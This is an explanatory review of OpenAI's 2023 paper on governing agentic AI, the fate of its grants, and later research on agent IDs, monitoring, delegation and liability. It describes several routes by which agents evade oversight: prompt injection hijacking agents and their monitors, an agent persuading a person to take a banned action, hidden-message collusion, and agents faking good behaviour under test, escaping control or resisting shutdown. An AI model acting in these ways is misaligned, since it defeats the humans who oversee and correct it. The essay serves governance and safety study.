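# Reception and Influence of OpenAI's 2023 Paper and Grants on Governing Agentic AI

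## What OpenAI published in December 2023, and what became of the grants

In December 2023 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published a white paper on keeping AI agents safe and accountable. Alongside it, the company offered outside researchers grants of $10,000 to $100,000 to work on questions its own staff had left open. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues complex goals by taking actions, such as searching the web, buying things or running code, with only light human supervision. Most people at the time knew language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, as something that answered questions, but developers were already connecting them to tools. OpenAI had released two products that were steps towards agents: GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT, and the Assistants API, a service for building assistants into other companies' software.

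Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, declined to sort software into agents and non-agents. They proposed a scale, "agenticness", for how far a system can adaptably achieve complex goals in complex surroundings with little direct supervision. It has four components:

- Goal complexity covers how hard the goal would be for a human and how wide a range of goals the system can handle. A system that answers analytical questions about programming and law has more of it than one that merely labels each question as "programming" or "law".
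- Environmental complexity rises with the number of domains, stakeholders and tools, and with the length of the task. A program that plays every board game expertly outranks one that plays only chess.
- Adaptability is the capacity to cope with the unexpected, where human customer-service staff beat automated systems that follow fixed rules.
- Independent execution is how reliably the system reaches its goal without human help. A car that drives itself under certain conditions has more of it than a car whose driver must steer throughout.

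The definition of agenticness doesn't imply that a system is conscious or has a will of its own, and *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* generally assumes that people set the goals. Treating agenticness as a scale suits the paper's purpose because precautions can increase with risk. But the definition doesn't include a cut-off, which anyone drafting a law or an insurance contract needs.

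### Who answers for the plane ticket

The paper's argument centers on three parties. The model developer trains the model. The system deployer builds and runs the larger system around it, which includes writing its standing instructions, connecting it to tools and giving users an interface. The user starts a particular session and sets the goal. A company can fill more than one role or share a role with other companies. In the paper's example of a scheduling assistant that runs on the Assistants API, OpenAI is the model developer, OpenAI and the maker of the app are both system deployers, and the customer who wants a meeting is the user.

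Suppose a user outside Japan asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. By the time the user notices, it is too late for a refund. The developer could have built a model that followed users' wishes more reliably. The deployer could have blocked any action the user hadn't explicitly approved. The user could have refused to let a system with a reputation for mistakes make purchases, and even the airline could have required a human's consent before selling the ticket. Since each of them could have prevented the loss, each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues also worry that people will be blamed for harm they had no reasonable way to prevent.

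Shavit and colleagues argued that accountability should make harm rarer and milder as efficiently as possible, which requires that somebody have a reason to take the necessary steps. They therefore held that at least one "human entity" (a person, corporation or other legal entity, never an AI system alone) should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. Other scholars had proposed making agents legal persons with compulsory insurance, or creating special regulatory regimes. Shavit and colleagues wanted society to agree on baseline best practices that prudent developers, deployers and users would routinely follow, so that after an accident people could check who had failed to follow them.

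Shavit (2024), in *Practices for Governing Agentic Systems*, a talk to the OpenAI Forum, replaced the paper's cheesecake example with one about a California roll and a $2,000 ticket. The talk also covered a real case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a bereavement discount. The passenger sued, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible, and the airline lost.

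The look-back method works only when somebody has skipped a step. If all three parties followed the baseline in full and the agent still bought the ticket, the method picks out nobody, while the principle requires at least one of them to answer for the loss. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* offers no further rule to settle such cases, and it states that it has no strong recommendations yet on how to structure accountability. It was meant to inform debates about regulation, private contracts and the standards that courts apply, without steering them too firmly.

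### The seven practices

The baseline would grow out of seven practices. Many were already in some use in 2023, and Shavit told the forum audience that they should not surprise anyone who had built AI systems.

| Practice | What it involves, and for whom | A question the authors left open |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating suitability | The deployer or the user tests whether the agent can do the intended task reliably under the conditions it will meet. | How much testing is enough? |
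| Constraining actions and requiring approval | The deployer blocks some actions outright and makes the agent wait for the user's approval before high-stakes ones. | How can users avoid becoming a rubber stamp? |
| Default behaviours | The model developer, sometimes with the deployer, shapes the agent to cause little disruption and to ask when the user's wishes are unclear. | What should happen when two defaults conflict? |
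| Legibility | The deployer shows the user the agent's reasoning and a ledger of its actions. | Should deployers have to reveal the agent's whole "internal monologue"? |
| Automatic monitoring | The deployer or the user runs another AI system that checks the agent's reasoning and actions. | How can a deployer verify that the monitor catches mistakes if both systems had similar training? |
| Attributability | An identifier, probably the deployer's job, lets third parties trace a high-stakes action to an accountable person or organisation. | Which existing systems, such as internet certificate authorities, could serve for this? |
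| Interruptibility | The deployer makes sure that the user can stop the agent at any time without leaving its task in a harmful state. | Should an agent ever be able to prevent its own termination? |

Much of the paper concerns how these practices can fail, and their weaknesses are connected. Testing is the obvious safeguard, but so far a poor one. A useful agent takes many actions in sequence, so small error rates compound. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and errors are independent, the agent completes a 100-step task without a mistake only about 37% of the time. One early deployer, who was building an agent to troubleshoot Amazon's cloud services, tested its information gathering, calculations and reasoning separately. That helps, but it doesn't establish that the agent will combine them properly. Shavit and colleagues knew of few better options than testing the whole agent in conditions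 close to real use. Until evaluation improves, they suggest relying on other practices, such as human approval.

A user who must approve many of an agent's actions soon stops considering each one. An agent could also get around an outright ban. If it may send email but may not take some other action, it could persuade a person to take that action for it.

Legibility is less work for the user, who can look through the record afterwards. But agents can produce thousands of words per action, and a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes out, may not match how it really reached its answer. A monitoring system is meant to address these problems, and Shavit described it in the talk as in many ways the most promising of the seven practices. If the same model does the monitoring, the computing bill can double, which gives deployers who compete on price a reason to skimp. The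 monitor can also fail together with the agent. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material an agent reads to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions, and the same text may hijack a monitor that reads it.

"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" proposes identifiers for cases where prevention has failed, such as when a criminal runs an agent to scam strangers. It would allow anonymity in many circumstances, and it predicts that bad actors will try to forge identifiers.

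Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause problems. If a user halts an agent that has invited only two of the five people needed for a meeting, those two will expect a meeting that hasn't been arranged. "Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" suggests that agents prepare a fallback, such as a script to notify the two invitees. A shutdown should also reach every sub-agent the agent has started. If the user can't or won't act, the deployer or the operator of the computer chips could step in, but they would need to know roughly what jobs they are running, which poses some risk to privacy.

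The deployer has a part in every row of the table, but the deployer is often two firms, as with the scheduling assistant. "Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" puts the division of duties between firms that share a role outside its scope. A reader who accepted the whole scheme would therefore not know whether OpenAI or the app's maker should have asked for approval before the purchase.

Shavit and colleagues also wrote that the seven practices are not enough to fully mitigate the risks of the AI systems of the day, let alone catastrophic risks from advanced ones. They left out methods of training a model to be capable and to follow its user's goals, since those methods were changing too fast to codify. They also left out protecting agents from hijacking, even though they expected it to be a significant challenge that would need new practices. That omission seems odd, given that hijacking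 is their main example of how a monitor might fail.

Some harms would remain even if every party behaved well, and *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* treats these separately as indirect impacts. Firms may rush to adopt unreliable agents because a rival has. Workers may lose jobs. Automation may help cyberattackers more than defenders, or the reverse. Many agents may also fail at once because they share training data or infrastructure. In the paper's example, a company's loan-approval chatbot normally fails 1% of the time, and a few staff handle those failures. If the chatbot one day fails on everything, loan approvals halt.

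### The call for proposals

The open questions also served as the research agenda for the grants. OpenAI's call for applications, *Research into Agentic AI Systems* (2023), listed each of the seven practices as an area of interest, along with the indirect effects. Applications opened on 14 December 2023 and closed on 20 January 2024. OpenAI planned to notify the selected applicants by 9 February, pending compliance checks. Projects were to last three to eight months. Anyone could apply, though the company particularly welcomed academic, non-profit and independent researchers and ruled out commercial products. Besides cash, it might provide API credits, which pay for use of its models, or ChatGPT Plus subscriptions.

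OpenAI said it would judge proposals on their ability to produce actionable research into the impacts and risks of agentic systems. The criteria included relevance to the areas of interest, methodology, the applicants' background and skills, and fit with the company's mission. OpenAI especially wanted solutions that could influence how developers built agents in the near term, for example within 12 months. This preference, the short project length and the $100,000 ceiling probably favoured small engineering and policy studies over basic research. A project that began straight after notification would have finished between May and October 2024.

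In the same month, OpenAI also launched the Superalignment Fast Grants for research on how humans could steer and trust AI systems much smarter than themselves. Those awards ranged from $100,000 to $2 million and had a different deadline, 18 February 2024. A notice from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, *OpenAI research grants* (2023), correctly listed two programmes, but Tom's Guide, in *OpenAI is paying researchers to stop superintelligent AI from going rogue*, described the agentic awards as part of the Superalignment grants. The mix-up matters when tracing results because the larger programme also funded work on agents.

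### Recipients and results

OpenAI did make awards. In April 2024 Shavit told the forum that a colleague, Rosie (presumably the co-author Rosie Campbell), had led a programme that "allocated a whole bunch of large grants to various folks", and that the team was looking forward to the first results. This is the best available evidence about the outcome, but it is thin because it comes from the funder and Shavit did not give the number of awards, their total value or the recipients' names.

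Beyond that, a search found no list of recipients, no grantee named in acknowledgements, CVs or university news, and no finished work that credits the programme. A search of such scattered sources can't be complete, so there may well be grantees whom nobody has publicised. On its page for the paper by Shavit and colleagues, OpenAI says only that the grant programme has closed. Its grants portal presents active programmes and has no obvious place for reporting what a closed one paid for.

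Later papers on the same questions don't show what became of the grants. *Research into Agentic AI Systems* had asked for practical ways to verify an agent's identity, and *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) describes digital credentials with which an agent can prove whom it acts for and what it may do. Its acknowledgements list five individuals and no OpenAI grant. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) analyses AI agents using the law of agency, which governs people who act on another's behalf. Kolt thanks commenters and workshop audiences and doesn't mention an OpenAI grant either. Authors sometimes forget to credit a funder, so OpenAI may still have funded either paper, but a shared subject is no reason to assume it did.

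*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024) comes closest to being a paper funded by the agentic grants, but its OpenAI funding came from the other programme. It examines how agents might deceive their overseers by hiding messages to each other inside ordinary-looking content. One of its authors credits "an OpenAI superalignment fast grant", alongside several other funders. A reader who relied on the Tom's Guide description could easily attribute the paper to the agentic grants.

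*OpenAI reveals cyberdefense breakthroughs* (Crowley, 2024) reported in June 2024 that OpenAI had shared some of the projects from its Cybersecurity Grant Program, which dates from 2023. Company habit alone therefore doesn't explain the lack of a similar account of the agentic AI grants. The awards may have been too small for anyone to think them worth a blog post, or little may have come of them, but no public evidence shows which.

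### Outside funding since

One of the cybersecurity projects dealt with prompt injection, the kind of hijacking that Shavit and colleagues had set aside in the white paper. According to Crowley, the Wagner Lab at the University of California, Berkeley was working with OpenAI on techniques to protect language models from it. The money for this work came through a security programme, not through the grants for agent governance.

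Most of OpenAI's other support for outside researchers has been general. Its Researcher Access Program gives researchers up to $1,000 in API credits, valid for 12 months, to study agents or other topics. In 2026 OpenAI funded policy research on a larger scale. After more than 400 people and organisations responded to its call, it announced $1 million in grants and up to $1 million in API credits in *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*. This time OpenAI named the recipients, but the programme was not specifically about agents.

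In December 2025, OpenAI co-founded the Agentic AI Foundation with the AI company Anthropic and the payments company Block (OpenAI, 2025). It sits under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. The Agentic AI Foundation is meant to be a neutral steward of open infrastructure that lets agents from different makers work together, not a grant scheme for safety research. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a simple format for giving agents project-specific instructions.

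The closest successor to the 2023 call is the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which pays people outside the company to work on safety and alignment. An April 2026 report from the news site Help Net Security, carried in Granted AI's funding directory *1,000+ Opportunities*, lists "agentic oversight" as one of seven priority areas. Others include robustness, privacy-preserving safety methods and high-severity misuse. Applications closed on 3 May, and OpenAI was to notify successful applicants by 25 July. The fellowship began on 14 September 2026 and runs until 5 February 2027.

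## Agent identifiers and visibility into AI agents

One of the questions OpenAI offered to fund was how an outsider can tell which agent did something and who should answer for it. Researchers took up this question, though no finished work credits the 2023 grants. The white paper covers it in about half a page. Between 2024 and 2026, other researchers turned the idea into detailed designs, and the US standards agency began a project on agent identity.

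### A registration number for each agent

Shavit and colleagues suggested giving a unique identifier to each instance of an agent, meaning one running copy with its own user and history. Like a business registration, the identifier would contain information about the user and others accountable for the agent. Shavit and colleagues hoped this would make people like the scammer in the white paper hesitate, because a victim could trace the agent back to its user.

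Identifiers would generally be optional, because requiring them everywhere would make it easier to spy on how people use AI. In high-stakes dealings, such as those involving money or private data, the other party could refuse to go ahead without one. Shavit and colleagues added in footnotes that an identifier might name the AI model, its certifications, and the data centre and chip running the agent, which would help someone switch the agent off. If the agent used a bank account, the authorities could also look for its user by tracking access to the account.

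The scheme can only help people who know they are dealing with an agent. If an agent helps a hacker develop an attack, the victim never gets the chance to ask for identification. Somebody would also have to issue and check identifiers on a far larger scale than business registrations, which last for years, because an instance may be a single chat session.

### From identifiers to visibility

In *Visibility into AI Agents* (January 2024), Chan, Ezell and colleagues made identifiers part of a broader scheme for visibility, which they define as information about who uses AI agents, where, why and how. This information can help trace who is responsible for a harm, and it can also reveal harms that have no obvious victim to report them. In one example, a company's agent screens CVs, interviews candidates, makes the hiring decision and later assesses the people it hired. If the agent is biased,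 this may only become clear when someone compares hiring across many companies over a long period.

They assessed three measures, which would put information in different hands.

| Measure | What it does | Who holds the information |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifiers | Show that an AI agent, or which one, is involved in an interaction | The deployer attaches them. Tool providers, the other party to a transaction and other agents may see them. |
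| Real-time monitoring | Flags or blocks problem behaviour as it happens | The deployer can check everything the agent does. A tool provider can check requests to its own service. Neither has to store them. |
| Activity logs | Keep selected inputs and outputs for later investigation | Deployers and tool providers keep them. Regulators might get summaries, or named records if they show a compelling need. |

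An identifier in this scheme can be less specific than OpenAI's. It might show only that an AI agent is involved, through a watermark on an image or a line of text in a request to another company's software. A deployer could add information by attaching an "agent card", which would describe the underlying system (such as its test results and past incidents), the particular instance (its goal, tools and permissions, and whether another agent created it) and the people and companies behind it. A regulator who received reports of a financial scam could match the identifier on the transactions to the card, then ask the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down.

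Monitoring suits clear rules, such as a spending cap or a ban on leaking sensitive data. Identifiers make it more useful, because some bad behaviour is only visible across several agents. If a group of agents colludes to raise prices, each may look harmless on its own. Logs are better for slow harms such as biased hiring, but investigators may need them long after the agent has stopped running. Many business customers don't want logs kept that long. Some cloud providers had already promised not to keep logs, although Google's promise still allowed it to keep them for 72 hours.

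All of this assumes that there is a deployer. Someone who downloads a model and runs it without one could avoid every measure in the table, and a criminal might do so for that reason. Chan and colleagues therefore looked for other companies that such a user would still need. Anyone running a very large number of agents will probably rent chips, since that is usually cheaper than buying them. The compute provider could notice the demand and ask for proof that the customer has visibility measures. Tool providers could also refuse access to agents that lack an identifier from a trusted deployer.

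An agent might get round a bank's refusal by using the bank's website as a human would. Chan and colleagues suggested tests to distinguish people from software, or identity checks for high-risk actions, but recognised that agents might forge or steal identity documents. They also hoped that users would prefer interfaces built for agents because these are more convenient. A year later, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) warned that agents could soon handle ordinary websites, which would leave little time to encourage separate channels.

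Such enforcement would also give a few companies a great deal of power. A handful of firms dominate cloud computing, so monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society. If the most useful tools accepted only certified deployers, people would have to use those deployers even if their logging was invasive. Partly for these reasons, *Visibility into AI Agents* calls for more research and voluntary trials before anyone imposes requirements.

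### How an ID would work

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, June 2024) develops the idea of an identifier and proposes one for each instance, not just each model, because two sessions with the same model can behave very differently. For example, one user may have given harmful instructions, or an attacker may have hijacked only one of the sessions.

An agent identifier has the basic form `system_identifier:instance_identifier`. A hypothetical booking assistant might have the ID `travelbot-2:58213`. The first part is the same for every session with that version of the assistant, and the second part is specific to one session, so it changes when the user opens a new chat. If a customer trains the model further, the first part changes because the system may now behave differently. A saved conversation keeps its ID when the user reopens it, because earlier incidents may still matter.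 If the user asks for a second version of an answer and continues from both, each branch gets its own ID with a link to the original.

The ID also carries or links to "attributes", any other facts that would help someone decide how to deal with the agent. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggested starting with a system card (the developer's description of the system), a database of incidents involving that system, and the IDs of parent and child agents. For example, someone running an influence campaign might have one agent create many more, each aimed at a different person. An investigator who found one of them could follow the parent IDs back to the original.

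None of this is useful if attackers can fake it. *IDs for AI Systems* considers three threats and suggests an existing technology for each:

- In tampering, an attacker changes the ID on its way to the recipient. The encryption that already protects web traffic would prevent this.
- In ID spoofing, an attacker makes a false ID and pretends that a reputable deployer issued it. The real deployer can guard against this by signing its IDs digitally.
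- In instance spoofing, an attacker takes a genuine ID and uses it for a different agent. The defence is to bind the ID to the agent's particular outputs, as C2PA, a technical standard for recording the origin of images and other content, does for its claims.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* points out that if a signature binds an ID to an output by covering both, even a harmless edit to the output makes the ID invalid. A valid signature also doesn't show that the ID's attributes are true. Chan and colleagues noted that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating the original system card. An ID that linked to that card would have been genuine but out of date.

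### The scam calls

Chan and colleagues illustrated the use of agent IDs with a hypothetical fraud. A user starts an agent to make scam phone calls. The agent creates several sub-agents, possibly through different deployers, and each one places calls through a telephone company. The company stores each sub-agent's ID with the records of its calls. When victims complain, the company tells the police, who ask the deployers for their logs, with a warrant if necessary. The police then follow the links from child to parent IDs to find the original agent and the person who started it.

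The police could already do much of this without agent IDs. If the telephone company had recorded the sub-agents' IP addresses, which identify connections to the internet, investigators could ask internet providers to trace them. This could take more time and effort, and IP addresses can change or be shared by several people. Chan and colleagues claimed only that, on a conservative view, IDs would save time in this case without enabling anything otherwise impossible.

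The scammer could also avoid IDs by choosing a deployer that doesn't issue them or by running the agents without a deployer. The telephone company might respond by requiring an ID before it lets any agent make calls. Even then, a user can break the link from child to parent by copying the contents of one session into a new one by hand, and a scammer has every reason to do so. The example makes a rather weak case for IDs, at least against people trying to hide.

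The case for agent IDs is stronger when an agent malfunctions, because an honest user has no reason to interfere with the ID. For example, an agent that recommends films and products might malfunction and start spamming discussion forums. Each forum can already revoke the agent's access, but the agent can then move on to services that have no record of it. If the agent had the same ID everywhere, several services could report it to its deployer, which could shut it down and tell the user.

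### Privacy, surveillance and exclusion

The same ability to recognise an agent everywhere worries critics of IDs, and *IDs for AI Systems* sets out many of the objections. An identifier alone reveals nothing about the user, but the times and details of an agent's activities might, and a deployer may keep a database that matches IDs to customers' accounts. Hackers could steal this database, or a government could demand it. Chan and colleagues propose showing each party only what it needs, so that perhaps only the authorities could see the user's identity. They concede that whoever obtains this information could pass it on.

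Services could also record the IDs they encounter, much as websites track visitors with cookies. Records of a personal assistant that runs for months would reveal a lot about its owner's preferences. Advertisers could then try to influence what the assistant buys, and political campaigns could use it to influence how its owner votes. Chan and colleagues suggested little beyond further study of this problem. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that attackers could use leaked records to identify which agents are worth hijacking and which websites to plant a prompt injection on.

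If IDs are easy to fake, people may face accusations over what someone else's agent did, and may lack the money or expertise to show that the system is at fault. Chan and colleagues therefore thought investigators shouldn't treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

Exclusion is harder to deal with. People who run their own agents might lose access to services because they have no deployer to issue an ID. Chan and colleagues proposed a free, automatic ID service for them, modelled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues security certificates to websites. They also recommended that services limit how fast agents without IDs can make requests, rather than block them. Companies might also start ranking users by information in their IDs and unfairly refuse some of them.

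These replies reduce the pressure on users but don't remove it. OpenAI's proposal relied on identifiers staying optional in ordinary life. If agents with IDs come to deal mainly with each other, an agent without one will be much less useful, and Chan and colleagues accepted that its user may then have no real choice. As a partial remedy, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the user's identity and release it only when there is good reason, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. The paper still warns that losing anonymity could discourage whistleblowers, and that linking agents to people wouldn't be appropriate for every use.

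### Who influenced whom

OpenAI's paper was only one origin of this work. It cites *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), an earlier paper led by Alan Chan, and follows it in using the phrase "agentic AI systems". Shavit, Miles Brundage and Cullen O'Keefe, who all co-wrote OpenAI's paper, had also written a 2023 paper on AI regulation with a large group that included Markus Anderljung and Noam Kolt. Anderljung and Kolt later co-wrote both *Visibility into AI Agents* and *IDs for AI Systems*.

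*Visibility into AI Agents* apparently cites the white paper and, like it, describes agents as an "impact multiplier". Its acknowledgments list Shavit among 14 people thanked for feedback and conversations. It names no grant, and the grants can't have prompted it because it appeared weeks before OpenAI was due to choose its grantees.

The white paper's influence is clearest in *IDs for AI Systems*, which states that it builds on "the preliminary discussion of IDs" there and in *Visibility into AI Agents*. The paper has no acknowledgements or funding statement, and nothing connects it to the grants except its June 2024 date, which was late enough for a grant-funded project to have produced a paper. It proposes a design and recommends limited experiments, but reports no deployment.

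### Permission as well as identity

An ID can show an airline which agent is trying to buy a ticket, but not whether the user agreed to the purchase. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, which Tobin South wrote with Chan and others in January 2025, adds a way to show the user's agreement. It extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, two widely used protocols that let people log in to one service through another or give one app access to data in another, such as a calendar app reading an airline itinerary.

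The user logs in with an identity provider, such as Google, and registers the agent there. The system then uses three digital records called tokens. A user token identifies the person, and an agent token describes the agent and may contain the kind of ID Chan and colleagues designed. The user signs a delegation token, which refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do and when its permission expires. A booking site could check all three tokens before accepting an order and enforce a spending limit. If a prompt injection hijacked the agent, the site could still refuse anything outside the agent's permissions.

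The identity provider could follow a user's agents from one service to another. South and colleagues suggested giving each agent a different pseudonym for every service, so that services couldn't combine their records to track it. But the malfunctioning agent in *IDs for AI Systems* was easier to stop because every forum saw the same ID. With pseudonyms, only the provider could link an agent's activity across services, so users and services would have to trust the provider more.

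*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* cites OpenAI's paper to explain what agents are and why they need safeguards, but its work on identifiers builds on the two 2024 papers led by Chan. The delegation framework is a proposal, although the protocols it is based on are in everyday use.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents*, also from January 2025, cites the white paper only as one of several sources for definitions of an agent. OpenAI had thanked two of the later paper's senior authors, Seth Lazar and Gillian Hadfield, for their advice on the white paper. Chan and colleagues treated agent IDs as something still to be built. They noted that adoption faces an obstacle because an ID is useful only if other parties recognise it, whereas a tool for undoing an agent's mistakes helps its first user immediately.

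They were also wary of certificates that an ID might carry. The company TRUSTe used to certify websites' privacy policies, often without checking them, and one study found that the certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

### Standards and a first registry

Official work on standards is at an early stage. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues outlined a possible project for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. As the law firm Hogan Lovells explains in *Shaping the future of AI security*, NIST would use commercially available technology to demonstrate how organisations can identify agents and control what they do. The project would produce a practical guide for organisations, but not a system that lets strangers on the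 internet check each other's agents.

The draft attracted over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announces a 10 November talk on NIST's next steps. The project addresses the same problem as OpenAI's proposal but has no known link to the white paper.

A small registry does exist for AI systems that write scientific papers. *AICID* (Vidal and Monperrus, 2026) presented an early prototype modelled on ORCID, which gives human researchers permanent identifiers. Each public record names the AI system, its underlying model and a human operator, who must have an ORCID account and is accountable for the system's work. This closely resembles the business registration idea in OpenAI's white paper, but *AICID* cites neither the white paper nor any of Chan's papers. The identifier belongs to an author rather than a session, and when a new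 model comes out, the operator decides whether the AI scientist is still the same one.

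## How researchers and policy groups used the paper, and the dispute over voluntary practices

Researchers who cite the white paper usually borrow one idea from it and combine it with a framework from elsewhere. None of its better-known successors seems to have adopted the seven practices as a set.

### What citing works take from the paper

OpenAI's definition of agenticness has had modest use beyond the two January 2025 papers on delegation and infrastructure. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) cites the white paper and nine other works for a general description of agentic AI. Kolt instead took a definition from *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, the 2023 paper led by Alan Chan, as did *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a public database of agents already in use.

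For the database's second edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) selected agents for their autonomy, goal complexity, environmental interaction and generality. These criteria overlap heavily with OpenAI's components of agenticness, but Staufer and colleagues credit three other papers and don't cite OpenAI's. They also set cut-offs, which OpenAI's scale lacks. For example, an agent has enough goal complexity if it can take a high-level instruction and reliably make at least three tool calls on its own.

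Other researchers have made more use of the individual practices, as *IDs for AI Systems* did with attributability. Casper and colleagues cite the white paper as one of several efforts to make agents' operation more visible. Kolt's article draws on it most widely, citing it in nine of 220 notes.

### An agent told to make a million dollars

Kolt considers a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, starting with $100,000. The user doesn't say which platform to use, what to sell or how to market it. A human agent given these instructions would have to work out what the principal reasonably wanted, and American agency law sometimes requires the agent to ask. Kolt cites Shavit and colleagues for a similar approach to AI, in which agents are built to be uncertain about their users' goals and so are more likely to ask for clarification.

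Kolt also uses the white paper to explain why punishment should fall on people. Fines and prison deter human agents because humans value money and freedom. AI agents don't necessarily value either, and a developer who made them care about their own money would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Kolt therefore cites, with apparent approval, OpenAI's principle that a human entity must always be accountable.

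Kolt is more doubtful on other points. Developers can read an agent's intermediate reasoning, which might make the agent easier to supervise than an employee, but Kolt cites OpenAI's warning that these records may become too long for users to follow. Kolt calls using AI agents to monitor other agents promising but "potentially perilous". The monitors have the same weaknesses as the agents they check, and people may rely more heavily on a monitored agent, so a failure could do more damage. Monitoring also only finds problems, and someone still has to act on them.

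Kolt differs most clearly from Shavit and colleagues on liability, although Kolt doesn't present this as a reply to OpenAI. Shavit and colleagues look for a practice that someone failed to follow, whereas Kolt would consider who was able to prevent the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. Kolt's approach could settle cases in which everyone followed the practices, because a well-resourced developer or deployer might still have to pay. But following the practices would no longer protect a company from liability, so it would have less reason to follow them to the letter.

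Kolt recognises that liability rules can also backfire. If courts expected more of specialised agents than of general ones, large companies might avoid building specialised agents and leave them to smaller firms whose agents are less safe.

### Standing in the literature and in policy

Raji and Bashir's review of research on governing agents cites the white paper to support its general description of agents and some remarks about the duties of developers and deployers, but doesn't include it among the core texts. They narrowed more than 3,000 search results to 54 publications, then removed 33 that had not been peer reviewed. The remaining 21 include Kolt's article, a paper on law-following AI led by Cullen O'Keefe (a co-author of the white paper) and *Visibility into AI Agents*.

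This is weak evidence that the paper lacked influence, because the peer-review rule would have excluded a company white paper however widely it was read. Raji and Bashir's description of Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, released in January 2026, is more telling. They call it apparently the only formal framework specifically for agentic AI, so although they knew of OpenAI's paper, they evidently didn't consider it a formal framework of that kind.

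It is harder to show that governments and think tanks used the paper. Singapore's framework has four parts: assess and limit risks at the start, make humans meaningfully accountable, add technical controls, and enable users to act responsibly. Each has a rough counterpart in the white paper. But Raji and Bashir don't trace the framework to OpenAI, and these ideas are common enough in AI governance that two groups could easily have arrived at them independently.

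### The case against relying on voluntary practices

Critics of voluntary governance can object that nothing in the white paper obliges anyone to follow its practices. Staufer and colleagues make this kind of objection about the industry as a whole, concluding that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that structured requirements may be needed, but they do not mention OpenAI's proposals. Kolt's remark that principles "are not enough" refers to Kolt's own principles of inclusivity, visibility and liability, which Kolt thinks need new technical and legal infrastructure to support them.

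Shavit and colleagues recognized that the practices might become mandatory. They wrote that deployers "could be required" to ensure that users can always shut an agent down gracefully. They also thought it might be important to require deployers to test how much harm their systems could enable. In a footnote, they said the baseline might inform legislation and regulation.

Courts could also make practices that careful companies follow voluntarily binding on others, without a new statute. Professionals can be legally responsible for harm if they fall below a "standard of care", meaning what a reasonable and prudent party would have done. Shavit and colleagues hoped their baseline could help define such standards for agents. But the practices would become binding this way only after somebody had suffered harm, sued and persuaded a judge.

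If courts adopted the baseline, it would matter more who wrote it. OpenAI sells agents, so it has an interest in how much responsibility falls on its customers. Kolt raises the general problem that for-profit companies build the most advanced agents, and these agents don't by default show undivided loyalty to their users. Kolt and Shavit et al. both cite research by Cobbe and colleagues suggesting that companies may deliberately arrange AI supply chains to make responsibility hard to assign.

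The white paper gives this objection only partial support. Some of its open questions could shift duties onto customers, such as whether users should be responsible for approving only those actions that have a fallback procedure. But most of the practices fall to deployers, a role OpenAI often holds. Shavit and colleagues suggest that a deployer could bear some responsibility for significant ongoing harm it could have stopped, and they favour settling in advance how far companies will be responsible for harm even after humans have lost control of an agent.

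They also say that their three roles aren't meant as a fixed way to divide responsibility. If a hospital uses an agent for medical diagnosis, more responsibility may fall on the doctor, who is the user. If a company sells the agent to the public as a personal diagnostic app, more may fall on the app's developer.

A further objection is that the paper commits OpenAI to almost nothing. It lists 36 open questions in bullet points, and it mostly recommends what parties "could" do or what "may be important". The one clear commitment, in a footnote, is that OpenAI will test its models for dangerous capabilities under its existing Preparedness work. Shavit and colleagues had a reasonable defence, since agents were new and a premature rule might have been a bad one. That defence would be more convincing if OpenAI had published what its grantees learned about the open questions.

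In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues prefer voluntary trials to immediate requirements. They argue that regulators need to know how people use agents before they can tell which rules to change. For example, one agent might provide both financial and legal services, which usually have different regulators, or agents might collude in new ways that existing investigative powers don't cover. Yet many of the human arrangements the paper uses as models, such as company audits and freedom of information requests, depend on legal duties to disclose, so regulators may never get the information they need if disclosure is voluntary.

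### Agents that nobody can safely test

Some researchers think that waiting for experience would be dangerous with sufficiently advanced agents. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues make this case in *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents*, published in *Science* in April 2024. They are concerned about agents that developers train to plan over long periods in pursuit of a reward. A capable enough agent of this kind might find that the best way to secure its reward is to prevent humans from interfering.

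An agent that could tell it was being tested would have reason to behave well until the test ended, and an agent that had the chance to escape control during the test might take it. Cohen and colleagues conclude that tests would be either uninformative or dangerous. They propose that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this type and strictly control the resources needed to make them. The proposal would not cover ordinary shopping or scheduling assistants.

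This is a serious problem for the first of the seven practices, because it relies on realistic testing, which Cohen and colleagues consider unsafe for the most capable systems. The two papers are still compatible, since OpenAI's practices weren't meant to deal fully with catastrophic risks. But OpenAI's paper relies on accountability to encourage companies to develop stronger controls for those risks, whereas Cohen and colleagues want to stop companies from creating them. Their approach makes more sense for very large harms, since a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets.

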